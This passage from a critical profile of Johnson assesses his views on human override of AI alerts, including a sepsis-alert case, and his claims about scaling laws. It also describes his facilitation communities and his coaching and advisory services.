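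The magazine's version supports Johnson's general argument better than his own does. In it, a warning, a protocol and a chain of command together produced a bad instruction, although nobody meant any harm. It also shows why putting a person in the process may not be enough, since an experienced nurse was at the bedside and still had to defy a colleague to use his judgement. Johnson's advice to decide beforehand who can overrule an alert, and how, directly addresses this problem.

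One case can't show how often such alerts help or hurt. Early treatment matters in sepsis, so a rule that made alerts easy to dismiss could lead to deaths when the nurse is wrong. The magazine reports that later evaluations found a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic much less accurate than advertised, and that Epic says a newer version performs better. A hospital would need error rates for both the alerts and the staff who overrule them to set a sensible rule.

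Johnson's division of labour also has problems. He says that machines cannot reframe a problem or imagine anything new, but in the 2026 incidents described earlier, AI agents changed their plans when something went wrong. His rule doesn't depend on that claim, since an organisation can want a person to answer for a decision however capable the machine is. A harder problem came up in May 2026, when his guest Angelica Quicksey of New_Public, a nonprofit that works on online public spaces, told him about research in call centres, where staff burned out faster once machines had taken the easy calls. Johnson concluded that routine work can be restful and sometimes helps people develop their judgement. That makes it riskier to hand over to machines than his February guide suggests.

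He planned to present STEWARD to a group from the Technology Association of Grantmakers in late March. The full course, *Stewarding AI*, was to run on four dates in July 2026. It covers principles, workflows and everyday practices for using AI responsibly.

### Claims about scale

A scaling law is an observed pattern in which a model's prediction errors fall at a regular rate as developers increase computing power, data and model size. In his podcast notes of 28 March 2026, Johnson wrote that technology executives were quietly conceding that the scaling law "was never actually a law", and he called it silly to think that intelligence simply emerges from scale. He is right on the first point if a law has to hold forever, because researchers fitted these curves to past results. But a pattern can fall short of a law and still hold, and he does not say where this one has failed. On the second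 point, the curves track prediction errors, so even a perfectly reliable curve would not prove that intelligence emerges from scale. The rapid improvement of the leading models does not settle the question either, because developers change their methods while they add computing power, and both could contribute to the gains.

The claims introduced an interview with Beth Rudden, founder of Bast AI, who builds systems around an "ontology", a formal map of the concepts in a field and how they relate. She gave the example of a caregiver who asks why her husband is "acting weird" after an accident, while his medical record says "behavioral dysregulation". Rudden wants to build the map from records of how people try to connect the two descriptions. Johnson likes the approach but admits that executives and frontline workers would draw different maps, so choosing one is a political decision. He offers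 no test of whether such a system gives better answers than a large language model.

### Communities and advisory work

Johnson started three groups around his courses. One of them, the Untangled Collective, is a free community for people working on technology and society that meets online for workshops on subjects such as planning backwards. It had held its third event by early February 2026.

Johnson launched The Facilitators' Workshop in January 2026 with Kate Krontiris, an organisational strategist who also teaches *Master the Craft of Group Facilitation* with him. According to Facilitation Leadership Lab's page for the workshop, leaders attend monthly sessions where they practise a technique on their own stalled meetings and conflicts.

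Stewarding Complexity, a private group for board members, chief executives and other leaders, followed in February. Johnson runs it with Aarn Wennekers, whom he contacted after reading *Systems Thinking Isn't Enough Anymore*, in which Wennekers asks leaders whether they face a system they can design or one they can only navigate. In the group's second session, *From Control to Stewardship*, Johnson and Wennekers asked what leaders are still responsible for when they cannot guarantee results. A session in May, *Stay with it*, was about keeping a useful disagreement open when everyone would rather move on. Its event page shows 14 attendees.

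As of 30 May 2026, Johnson offered advice to organisations, training for their staff and individual coaching. Coaching clients commit to three months, with at least two one-hour sessions a month. Clients who praise him on his advisory page include Priya Vora, chief executive of the Digital Impact Alliance, a partnership he says he helped design at USAID. He names several coaching clients there, but gives no example of an organisation that changed its strategy on his advice.
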